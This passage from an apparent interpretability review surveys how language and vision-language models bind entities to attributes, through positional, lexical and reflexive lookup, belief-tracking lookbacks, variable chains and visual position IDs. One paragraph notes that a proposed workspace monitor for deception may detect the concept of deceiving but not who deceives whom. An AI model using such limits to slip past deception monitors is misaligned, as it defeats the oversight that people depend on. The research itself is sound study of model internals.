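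In lists of up to eight facts, the positions lay in sequence in activation space, with smaller gaps between later ones. Zhou could steer the model more reliably to positions that were further from their nearest neighbour, and the first position was the easiest to reach. This fits the earlier suggestion that a long text could give two people binding IDs too close together to tell apart.

Zhou also found that the position refers to the order of the facts rather than the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about someone in Carol's place, the activation resembled the usual pattern for the second fact in at least 96 per cent of cases in all three models.

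The overlap between order labels complicates the distinction between encoding errors and lookup errors. The probes found it both at the last token, where the model prepares its answer, and at the entities' own tokens in the context, so two people in the middle of a list can have similar order labels before the model is asked about them. The lexical link between Laura and her job may still be intact, so this is not yet an encoding error. But a tool that read only the order labels might pair Laura with the job of the person next to her in the list, even if the model still answered correctly.

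### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger summarised the patched runs in a formula that gives a score to the candidate answer in each clause i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses to which positional, lexical and reflexive lookup point. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for the clause that lexical lookup selects and 0 for every other, so this term raises the score of a single candidate. The reflexive term works the same way. The positional term is a bell curve N centred on i_P, which also raises the scores of nearby candidates. Its spread depends on the place in a list of n clauses:

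σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The weights w and the numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to data. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to one turns them into probabilities, so a candidate whose score is d higher than another's is e^d times as likely.

To see how much the spread matters, suppose w_pos is 10 (an illustrative value, not a fitted one) and only the positional term contributes.

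| Spread σ | Score of the right item | Score of its neighbour | Lead | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 1.08 | 6.9 | about 990 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | about 1.03 |

With the narrow curve, the model almost never picks the neighbour over the right item. With the wide curve it picks the two almost equally often, and even an item five clauses away trails the right one by only 0.54. A fairly weak lexical signal is enough to make up for such a badly blurred position. If lexical lookup adds 3 to the right item, its lead over the neighbour rises to 3.03, which makes it about 21 times as likely to be picked as the neighbour.

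If that signal is missing or weak, the model should mostly confuse people who are close together in the list. For example, if Laura is the tenth of 20 people, a model that gets her job wrong should give her the ninth or eleventh person's job more often than the first person's. The patched answers did cluster around the positional clause and became rarer with distance. This remains a prediction for ordinary mistakes, because the researchers created the conflict in these runs themselves. It is still useful for diagnosis. If a model kept giving Laura a job from the far end of the list, imprecise positional information would be a poor explanation.

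To fit the formula, the researchers used all 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a 20-clause list, with 150 patches for each. They scored the similarity between the predicted and actual distributions over the candidates from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. These are the results for gemma-2-2b-it on the music task.

| Terms in the formula | Similarity to the model's output |
|---|---|
| All three, with position as a bell curve | 0.95 |
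| All three, with position as a single clause | 0.85 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| None (every candidate equally likely) | about 0.5 |
| Position only, as a single clause | 0.44 |

The researchers describe the last row as the prevailing view. It does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all its probability on one clause, which is often the wrong one. But this is a strict version of the counting account. If the position can be blurred, position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item in the clause the question asks for. In qwen2.5-7b-it, the same blurred version scored 0.78 to 0.86 on this task, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for the full formula. So the counting account's main fault was treating the position as exact, and the two other mechanisms provide the rest of the improvement.

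For a 20-clause list, the formula has only 44 parameters to fit, compared with 8,000 distributions, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the 0.95. The formula simplifies by adding the three terms as if they were independent. In the patched runs, lexical lookup got stronger when it pointed close to the positional clause and weaker when it pointed close to the reflexive one.

### Filler text and the middle of long contexts

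Real documents rarely put 20 facts in a row, so the researchers placed filler between the clauses, with sentences such as "this is a known fact" that introduce nothing to keep track of. Again using gemma-2-2b-it and the boxes, they added up to 500 tokens between clauses, or about 10,000 in total. The mixture stayed much the same until the text reached about ten times its original length. Beyond that, lexical lookup lost influence, while positional lookup gained some but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause, and was stronger in the second half.

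They suggest that this combination may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long context, an effect known as "lost in the middle". This is plausible, but it rests on one small model and one task, and other research points to causes outside the lookup. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces the effect to what training rewards. Models trained on tasks that require information from far back favoured the beginning of a text, those trained on tasks weighted towards recent information favoured the end, and those trained on both together showed the dip in the middle. The two explanations are compatible, since training also produces the lookup mechanisms.

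The effect also varies with the model and the kind of question. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that Hunyuan-A13B was worse at retrieving facts 30 to 80 per cent of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and that further training on long texts reduced the problem. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the dip is clearest when the input fills up to half of the model's context window. In longer inputs, the advantage for facts near the beginning fades, and accuracy is better towards the end. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no dip when Claude looked up facts by drug, target and assay, even with 97.5 per cent of its context window in use. Each fact had a unique combination of names, the condition under which lexical lookup should do best, but the test did not examine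 the model's internals.

Filler also makes binding harder to read from a model's activations. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used texts that gave colours to two entities, and tested whether probes could recover one entity's colours from the activations at its token. The probes did only slightly better for that entity's colours than for the other's, and the difference disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that the model goes back to the source of the information when it is asked a question, instead of keeping the pairing in a fixed place. If a probe finds no binding at a later mention of Laura, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost track of her job.

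### Newer position encodings

The nine models in the original experiments all apply rotary position embeddings in every layer, but many newer models don't. In some, the layers that see only a nearby stretch of text receive position information, while those that see the whole text receive none. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching tests on 22 open models and 29 tasks to see whether this changes the lookup. Positional lookup was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models with rotary embeddings throughout, while lexical or reflexive lookup was the most common in all nine with a mixed design. Positional lookup's share of the answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms ranged from 22 per cent in the 2B version of Gemma 4 to 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B.

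These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that another team had trained identically except for their attention and position encoding. Restricting some layers to nearby text did not lower the ratio of positional to other lookups. Also removing position information from the remaining layers cut that ratio by about half and made the order labels harder to read. The accuracy of a probe for an item's place in a list of 20 fell from 95 to 83 per cent, while that of a probe for the object bound to the item stayed at 99 per cent.

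The mixed design did worse when items had similar names. In one test the text contained four keys, each made of four hyphenated words, and the model had to give the value for one of them. When the keys had no words in common, the model with rotary embeddings throughout scored 97 per cent and the mixed design scored 88. When the keys shared two words, the scores were 85 and 57. The mixed design was far better on tasks that ask for every matching value, which don't require the model to tell similar keys apart. On one of these it scored 81 per cent against 35. This qualifies the prediction about neighbours: a model that relies on position should confuse Laura with the next person in the list, but a model that relies on words may be more likely to confuse her with someone called Lauren.

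Training data can also affect how much a model relies on position or on matching content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared a model trained only on text with one also trained on images, and tested both on text. The text-only model relied mainly on position, while the model also trained on images relied mainly on matching content, which worked better on lists longer than those in training.

### Attention heads that fetch the answer

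Attention heads retrieve bound attributes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that, for questions about what is in a box, patching traced much of the model's behaviour to four groups of heads.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied what such heads match on. In Llama 3.1-8B they found nine heads that attended to the correct box in a list of nine. Within the space where a head compares queries with keys, they separated a part that tracks order, usually two or three dimensions, from a part that tracks the object's identity, usually nine or ten. Swapping either part between the correct box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. A single head can therefore add positional and lexical signals together, and their sum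 affects where it attends.

But a head that attends to the right word may not cause the model to give the right answer. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) gave three models with about a billion active parameters texts of the form "A lives in X. B lives in Y. A lives in", where the right continuation is X. Xu then disabled the five heads in each model that stood out for attending to the right city from the end of the text, replacing their outputs with an average. This raised Pythia 1B's accuracy from 49 to 86.4 per cent, while disabling five random heads in the same layers lowered it by 7.6 percentage points.

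All five heads in Pythia attended only slightly more to the right city than to the wrong one. Four of them attended mainly to the first token of the text, which is common in language models and often unrelated to the content. Xu's explanation is that their output interfered with the heads that looked up the city. Disabling any one of the five also improved accuracy, by 13 to 23 points.

In the other two models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, the same selection did find heads that helped, but they were not the most important ones. Disabling them lowered performance by 26.6 and 9.2 points respectively, while disabling heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 32.0 and 37.6. These are very small models, and Pythia could barely do the task, so attention patterns may well be a better guide in larger models. Even so, the result rules out inferring a model's lookup directly from its attention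 patterns.

The same caution applies to individual neurons as well as to heads. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) studied how models find the network address that a text gives for a named computer. It ranked neurons by how much information they carried about the answer, and separately by how much damage removing them did. The two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models.

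## Roles, characters' beliefs and variables that change

The lookup experiments used lists of fixed pairs, such as people and the foods they love. To report accurately on a dispute or a computer program, a model may also need to represent who acted on whom, what one person didn't know, or a variable's current value.

### Who did what to whom

"The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but differ in which animal is the agent, the one that acts, and which is the patient, the one acted on. A model relies heavily on order of mention when it binds people to jobs, but order alone doesn't determine who is the agent. In "The cat was chased by the dog", the cat comes first but is still the patient, so the model has to combine word order with grammar.

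Probes can recover roles very accurately under some conditions. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, which are larger than most models in binding research. The test sentences used four grammatical constructions and put each member of a pair, such as a doctor and a nurse, in both roles and both positions. A linear probe at the last token of the sentence identified the role correctly in about 98 per cent of cases.

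That probe was tested on a pair of nouns that was also in its training data. When the researchers trained it on two pairs and tested it on a third, such as driver and passenger, its accuracy was below chance at the last token and only 59 to 64 per cent at the noun's own token. The probes had apparently learned to detect that particular nouns were agents, rather than to detect agents in general. A tensor product would produce this pattern, because if the model multiplies each word's vector by a role vector, the direction that marks the doctor as agent differs from the one that marks the driver as agent.

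Earlier work found much weaker traces of roles. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared whole-sentence activations in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. In all four models, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer" than to "the author was saved by the lawyer". People who rated the same kinds of sentence pairs for similarity showed the opposite pattern. A linear classifier trained to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and patient mostly scored below 60 per cent accuracy.

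Part of the gap between these results probably comes from the classifier's task. Suppose the activation along one direction is positive when the man is the agent and negative when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's value from the other's then gives zero if the roles match and a positive or negative number if they don't. No single cut-off separates matches from mismatches well, so a linear classifier could fail even if every sentence encoded its roles clearly.

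Denning and colleagues found roles more easily in attention. In BERT, the attention weights of a single head were enough to tell matching from reversed roles with 79 per cent accuracy across 12 constructions. The verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most of these constructions. But *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) reports that one head in GPT-2 Small directed about half of the verb's attention to the right subject, although the model's predictions showed no clear sensitivity to roles.

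### Interventions on roles

Experiments that change a model's activations have given mixed results for roles. Dawlah and colleagues estimated a direction that should mark a given noun as the agent, and pushed the activations along it. This changed whom two of the three models named as the agent. If the direction carried the binding, the push should also have narrowed the difference between the model's answers to a sentence and to its reverse, but it affected that difference no more than a push along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. The edit may have been too weak, since a separate check of the editing method failed in all three models.

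They also removed part of what they call the workspace, a small portion of the residual stream whose directions correspond to words the model could say. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten directions most active at the noun reduced accuracy on role questions from 99 to 74 per cent. Accuracy on a comparison task, matching the two people to a professional cue, stayed at 92 per cent, and removing random directions had almost no effect. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same removal made little difference. In Gemma-3-12B, it also damaged the comparison task, so the loss there can't be attributed specifically to binding.

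Researchers have proposed monitoring the workspace for signs of deception. A probe restricted to the workspace identified roles in only 57 to 59 per cent of cases, slightly worse than a probe restricted to an equally large random part of the residual stream. A monitor of the workspace might detect the concepts of deceiving, a user and a model, but not who plans to deceive whom.

An experiment on neurons, like Xu's on attention heads, found that selectivity for the right information was a poor guide to usefulness. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four models of up to 57 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They disabled the neurons that responded most selectively to agents, then trained each model to answer questions about roles. The score on agent questions fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest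 models and rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest, though the 14.4-point rise was from a base of only about 10 out of 100. Each figure comes from a single run, but the same shift with size appeared in repeated runs on GPT-2 and Pythia.

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, found more compact mechanisms, but the eight roles they tested did not include agent and patient. They compared sentences such as one about a courier delivering a package "to the" office and one about delivering it "with the" truck. In Pythia-1B, 20 components accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the estimated effect for each of the four roles they report in detail. They estimated the effect from gradients, which approximate the results of patching. The preposition also indicates the role in these sentences, which makes the task easier than telling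 who chased whom.

There is stronger causal evidence for grammatical position, which overlaps with role but isn't the same thing. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used a tensor product with slots for subject, verb and object to imitate seven language models' activations at the full stop. For simple sentences, a separately trained decoder could reconstruct every sentence from the imitation. They also edited representations directly. In one example, the original sentence described a clever doctor helping a lawyer. After they moved "clever" from the subject's slot to the object's, the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

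When the grammar varied, slots based on a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence fitted the activations at the full stop much better than slots based on its syntactic position. Those activations may therefore mainly record word order, and later layers would still have to derive the roles from it.

So the causal evidence is weaker for agent and patient roles than for attributes. None of these experiments reverses who chased whom as cleanly as Feng and Steinhardt exchanged two people's cities by swapping binding IDs.

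### What a character believes

Suppose that in a story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing. If someone asks what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", even though Carla filled it with coffee. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, process stories of this form.

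They found that the model relies on what they call a lookback. While reading, the model makes two copies of reference information, such as "second character". One copy, the address, goes to the token that holds the useful content, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head there compares the pointer with earlier addresses and brings forward the payload from the one that matches. The reflexive lookup in *Mixing Mechanisms* also uses a pointer to find an earlier token again.

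Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favours this arrangement because the model processes the story before it receives the question. Storing content under an address is easier than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the steps are as follows.

1. The model gives each character, object and drink a label for its order of mention. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second of their kind. The labels for Carla and the cup are at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34.
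2. The model copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address. The payload beside them is the order label of the coffee itself. Both are there in layers 33 to 38.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their labels also reach the last token, as pointers. They match the address at "coffee", and attention brings back the label "second drink".
4. This label now becomes a pointer in its own right. The last token holds it in layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention follows it to "coffee" and fetches the word.

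The evidence for the last step is especially clear. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, with tea in her cup. They then patched the last token's activation from this story into the original one. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the activation contained the word itself. When they patched layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer in both stories, but it is the first drink in the original, so it is the answer the model would give if the activation held a pointer to "first drink".

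Another experiment tested the address. The researchers used a version of the story with its two sentences in the opposite order, and swapped activations between the tokens for the two drinks. This swapped the words' addresses and order labels but left the words in place. Around layers 33 to 38, the swap made the model answer with the other drink.

### When one character can see another

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the right answer changes, because Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a further lookback. It creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of this ID to retrieve information about the observed character.

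They tested this by copying activations from a story in which the character can see into one in which the character can't. A successful copy should change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activations of the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, copying either set alone failed, but copying both together worked. This is the result expected from a lookback, because replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched.

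The payload's contents are less certain. The results are consistent with it containing the order label of the observed character, but stories with only two characters are not enough to confirm this.

The researchers also analysed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is far larger than the models in most binding research. They report that the mechanism extends to a separate set of belief stories. But their experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the results help explain how it tracks beliefs when it succeeds but don't show which step goes wrong when it fails.

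These bindings attach a belief to a character, and that belief can differ from the model's own belief about the cup, which contains coffee whether or not Bob knows it. Using bindings to check a model's honesty requires distinguishing the two. Suppose a text states that Laura is a physicist and that Bob wrongly thinks she is a nurse. A probe that finds "nurse" bound to Laura may have found Bob's belief. If the model then answers "physicist", it is reporting the facts correctly, but a careless reader of the probe's result would think the model had contradicted itself.

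### Chains of variables in programs

Programs can bind a variable to another variable instead of to a value. If a program contains the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, finding the value of z means following a chain of three steps. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs like this. Each program had 16 assignments and a final query. The chain leading to the answer was up to four steps long, and other chains served as distractors.

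The model had three distinct stages of learning, with sharp rises in accuracy between them.

| Training steps | Accuracy | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | It gave a number, but without a method for choosing the right one |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | About 56% | It favoured numbers in the first two lines |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then above 99.9% | It could follow chains wherever the answer was |

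The shortcut in the middle stage worked surprisingly well because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Accuracy at this stage was already above 90 per cent when the answer was on the first line.

The researchers traced how the final model followed a chain by changing the number at its start and patching in activations from the changed program. In most programs that the shortcut couldn't solve, the value moved along the chain from one line to the next, mainly in layers 6 to 9. Heads in layer 11 then moved it to the answer. One head in layer 8 handled both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses the same operation. In four-step chains, the researchers could not trace the value past the second step, although the model still answered correctly.

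The model seems to store numbers and variable names in separate parts of the residual stream. The researchers found ten directions that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only the activations along these directions between programs produced the expected answer in 92 per cent of cases for numbers and 87 per cent for names.

The trained model still uses a shortcut that often moves a number on the first line to the final token almost immediately. A tool that looked for bindings only along the chain would miss this shortcut.

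### Assignment combined with other operations

A model may also need to calculate with a value after finding it. In *Assign and Add*, a two-layer transformer had to solve problems such as b = 17, b + 19, with sums that wrap around at 59. In the first layer, each number in an assignment attends to the variable before it, and the final token attends to the two items in the sum. This leaves a trace of "b" at 17 and at the final token. In the second layer, the matching traces direct attention from the final token to 17, and an MLP then does the addition.

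The same MLP handles sums with and without variables. It gave the right result for 99.94 per cent of number pairs when run with only the relevant part of the second attention layer. The model also solved 99.6 per cent of test problems that put a variable in a position where it had never appeared in training.

This separation helps diagnose errors. If a model of this kind answered 37 instead of 36, it could have retrieved the right value for b and then added wrongly, so a wrong answer alone would not show that the binding failed.

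Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for why models learn to bind variables in code so late. Early in training, frequent local patterns dominate, such as where an equals sign or a semicolon belongs. Attention concentrates on those symbols, which leaves little for the line that defines a variable. If the score of the most attended symbol exceeds that of the defining token by d, the defining token receives a share of roughly

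A ≈ e^(−d)

The training signal that could raise its score is proportional to A. With a difference of 3, A is about 5 per cent. With a difference of 7, A is about 0.1 per cent, so training hardly corrects the error. Zhao and Du call this gradient starvation.

Researchers trained a small transformer on artificial code and found that its attention began on the punctuation. Accuracy rose quickly once the model attended more to the variables than to the punctuation. The researchers then designed a training objective to counteract the early focus on punctuation, and tested it on models including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It improved variable binding more than twice as much as standard fine-tuning did. Their account implies that a model can write fluent code before it reliably tracks which value belongs to which variable.

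McCoy and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, on short Python programs that defined two functions and two lists, then applied one of the functions to one of the lists. The model had to match each name with its definition, and it answered more than 96 per cent correctly. Its behaviour stayed largely the same when they replaced its representations of the input with tensor product approximations. This is some evidence that the model has a structured representation of the program, but it doesn't show the steps by which the model finds a variable's value.

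### Contents that move

A binding can also go out of date. Suppose the coffee is in Box Z and someone then moves it to Box M. Because attention only runs backwards, the move can't change what the model computed at the token where it first read about the coffee, so a probe there could still return Box Z. The model has to record the move at a later token or work out the current location when asked.

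Kim and Schuster introduced a widely used test of this ability in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). Each text describes what several boxes contain and how items are then moved, added or removed, and the model must give the final contents of a box. Of the models tested without further training on the task, only the GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on large amounts of code, could do this to a meaningful degree. Denning and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models trained only to predict words struggle to track changing states.

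*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), by Prakash and colleagues, examined how models answer questions about the contents of boxes. It identified a small set of attention heads that use an entity's position in the text to retrieve what belongs to it. Fine-tuning improved this mechanism instead of creating a new one. But the contents of the boxes didn't move in these texts, so the experiments didn't test how models keep track of changes.

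Earlier direct evidence about changing states comes from a 2021 study by Li, Nye and Andreas. Prakash and colleagues (2025) report that it used linear probes to find and alter representations of entities whose states change. More recently, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* identified four groups of heads, but this evidence is less complete than the account of beliefs, in which each step has been located and tested.

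### Which mechanisms interventions have confirmed

The table separates bindings whose mechanism researchers have tested by changing activations from those for which they mainly have probes.

| Kind of binding | Evidence that the model uses it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A drink and the character who knows about it | Patching at each main step of the lookback | Short stories with two characters |
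| A variable and its value, through a chain | Patching, and swaps of separate number and name directions | A small model trained only on this task |
| A variable and its value, in a sum | An isolated circuit that adds correctly, with attention patterns for the lookup | A two-layer model |
| An item and its current box | Changes to state representations, and patching of heads | No comparable step-by-step account in the work above |
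| A word and its grammatical slot | Edits that move a word to another slot | Slot and role can differ |
| Agent and patient | Mostly probes, with a specific effect of removal in one of three models | Probes transfer poorly to new nouns |

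## Binding objects to features in images

Calling an encoding error "misperceiving" is close to literal with images, more so than with text. People who briefly see a red square and a blue circle sometimes report a blue square, which psychologists call an illusory conjunction. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make similar errors. Researchers can look inside a model to find out whether the error arose while the model took in the image or while it answered.

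### Illusory conjunctions in people

The classic explanation is Anne Treisman's feature integration theory. As *Attention and binding in visual working memory* describes it, the visual system first analyses colour and shape in separate parallel streams, then binds the features at the location a person attends to. Until someone attends to an object, its features are unbound and can change places with those of other objects, according to *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019).

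The errors can happen because the visual system uses the same code for red whether the object is a square or a circle. The codes for red, blue, square and circle therefore don't show which colour goes with which shape, just as a list of names and jobs doesn't show who has which job. Attending to one place at a time resolves the ambiguity because each place has only one colour and one shape. The theory also explains why people quickly find an object that differs from its surroundings in a single feature, but are slow to find a blue square among red squares and blue triangles. *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features* notes that damage to parts of the brain involved in visual attention can lead people to combine features from distant places.

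In a well-known experiment, Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed people three coloured letters with a black digit on either side. The participants had to name the digits first and then report the letters with their colours and positions, and they often gave one letter the colour of another. Treisman and Schmidt concluded that the digits had used up the attention needed for binding. *Demystifying visual awareness* argues instead that the whole task is too complex to do at once. It adds that the experimenters adjusted the display time until the task was hard enough to produce errors but not so hard that people guessed.

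It is also unclear at what stage such errors happen. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory reveal differential roles of attention* says only that a person shown a red triangle and a blue square may have "perceived, or at least reported" a blue triangle. *People with higher autistic traits show stronger binding for color–shape associations* distinguishes perceptual errors from memory errors, in which people retrieve a feature of the wrong item. These correspond roughly to encoding errors and lookup errors in a model.

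### An index of locations

A vision-language model usually consists of a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder turns the image into vectors for small patches, and the language model receives these vectors as image tokens along with the text tokens. An object often covers several patches, so the model has to keep track of which patches belong together and which colour goes with which shape.

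Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B does this by indexing objects by location. The final version of the paper, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, extends the finding to seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the main task, the model sees several coloured shapes and a caption that leaves one out, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". If the remaining object is a green triangle, Qwen2-VL finds it in three steps:

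1. At the words for each object in the caption, attention heads in layers 12 to 16 match the description to the image and retrieve that object's location.
2. At the last token, heads in layers 18 and 19 select the location that the caption hasn't covered yet.
3. Heads in layers 20 to 27 use this location to find the right image tokens and fetch "green" and "triangle".

The location vectors, called position IDs, do the same job as binding IDs in text. They don't depend on content, so the same ID marks whatever object is in a given place. In the Qwen models, the ID mostly encodes an object's place relative to the other objects, such as the top left of the group, rather than a fixed point in the image.

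To test whether the model uses these IDs, the researchers adapted Feng and Steinhardt's method of swapping binding IDs. They showed Qwen2-VL four shapes in a grid, asked for the colour of one, and swapped its position ID with another shape's in the attention keys of the image tokens. The image tokens still held the same colours, but the model gave the other shape's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of locations. The swap worked far better in layers 21 to 28, where the model fetches features, than in earlier layers.

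The 2026 version includes more realistic images, each with two coloured animals on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. For all three groups of heads and all seven models, editing the position IDs succeeded more than 79 per cent of the time in changing which animal's colour the model gave. The researchers tried many edit strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best results, so these figures are on the high side.

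The same heads seem to matter for counting. When Assouel and colleagues disabled the 250 most involved of the 2,560 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the model's accuracy at counting objects fell to zero. Disabling the 500 least involved heads left accuracy close to 70 per cent.

### Repairing the index

The models made more mistakes when objects shared features, for example when nine objects had only three colours and three shapes between them. The position IDs were also less distinct in these images. To test whether the less distinct IDs caused the mistakes, the researchers took clearer position IDs from images in which every object looked different and patched them in at the last token. The final column shows how much of the lost accuracy the patch recovered.

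| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, IDs patched | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91% | 69% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90% | 51% | 62% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75% | 41% | 52% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70% | 28% | 32% | 11% |

The first two rows come from the 2025 version, which patched the whole residual stream at one layer, and the others come from the 2026 version, which patched only the heads that select a location.

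Both versions conclude that binding errors can be traced directly to failures of the index, but the table supports only the weaker claim that a faulty index causes some of them. The patch gave the model the missing object's location but recovered at most about half of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may be due to the patch itself. Assouel and colleagues suggest that the IDs from LLaVA-1.5-7B were imprecise even for distinct objects, which would explain why those IDs helped so little.

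The patch also left the image tokens unchanged, so when it corrected an answer, the right colour and shape must already have been available in those tokens. At least the mistakes it corrected were therefore lookup errors, in which the model retrieved information from the wrong place, although judging by the answers alone they look just like illusory conjunctions.

### Order information from the encoder and the language model

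*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, from March 2026, traces the information in the location index to two sources, a strong one in the vision encoder and a weaker one in the language model. The experiments used three objects in a row or column and questions such as "Which colour is to the left of the green square?"

The researchers trained probes on the image tokens after they left the encoder but before the language model processed them. The probes identified each object's place in the row almost perfectly. They also worked on the empty background, classifying tokens above and below the left-hand square as "left". The encoder therefore spreads order information across whole strips of the image.

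Patching showed that the model uses these strips. The researchers replaced the tokens of the left and right squares with those from another image, choosing the colours so that only the order information changed. Replacing the squares alone did not reliably change the answer, but replacing them together with their strips did. The background can help with a question about what is "left of the green square" because the model has to compare places. To name the colour of the circle, a model only has to find the circle, which may be why changing the keys of the objects' own patches is enough to swap their colours.

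To isolate the language model's contribution, the researchers removed the encoder's order information by replacing each square with one of the same colour from an image where it stood alone in the centre, and the background with that of an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on squares fell from 100 to 60 per cent; guessing would give 33 per cent. Exchanging the squares' tokens alone now changed the answer when done in layers 11 to 20. The language model had computed its own order, which partly compensated for the loss of the encoder's.

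Unlike the other four models, Pixtral-12B got little order information from its encoder, and its language model appeared to construct the order itself. Pixtral answered only 55 per cent of the questions about squares correctly, while the others scored at least 98 per cent. The gap could arise because the language model's mechanism is weaker than the encoder's, but Pixtral also differs from the other models in many other ways.

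The researchers then tried to correct the models' mistakes on ordinary photographs by strengthening the encoder's signal. They added the directions their probes had found to every image token and asked the models whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it. Accuracy rose from 53 to 72 per cent in Gemma-3-4b and from 60 to 82 per cent in Qwen2-VL-2B. This corrected 40 per cent of Gemma's failures and 55 per cent of Qwen's, while random directions corrected 10 and 13 per cent.

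These figures are an upper bound because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the best strength for each photograph. When they fixed one strength in advance and tested it on other failures, it corrected 22 to 38 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 19 per cent for random directions. Each test included only 21 to 41 failures. The effect was clearer on simpler composite photographs, where a fixed strength corrected 46 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and 58 per cent of Gemma's.

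### Interference between similar objects

The repair experiments did not explain why shared features degrade the index. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) attribute the degradation to overlapping codes. A model could have a separate code for each combination of features, so that the codes for a green T and a green L had nothing in common. Or it could build both from the same code for green, which makes new combinations easier to handle but also makes the codes for the two objects similar.

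A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each object's code is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, all perpendicular and of length one. If the model searches for a green T by comparing codes, a green T scores 2, a green L or a red T scores 1, and a red L scores 0. Attention grows exponentially with the score. If we multiply the scores by 3 (an arbitrary choice) and surround the target with 49 objects that each share one of its features, its share of the attention is

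e⁶ / (e⁶ + 49e³) ≈ 0.29

With a separate code for each combination, the other objects would score 0 and the target's share would be

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 49) ≈ 0.89

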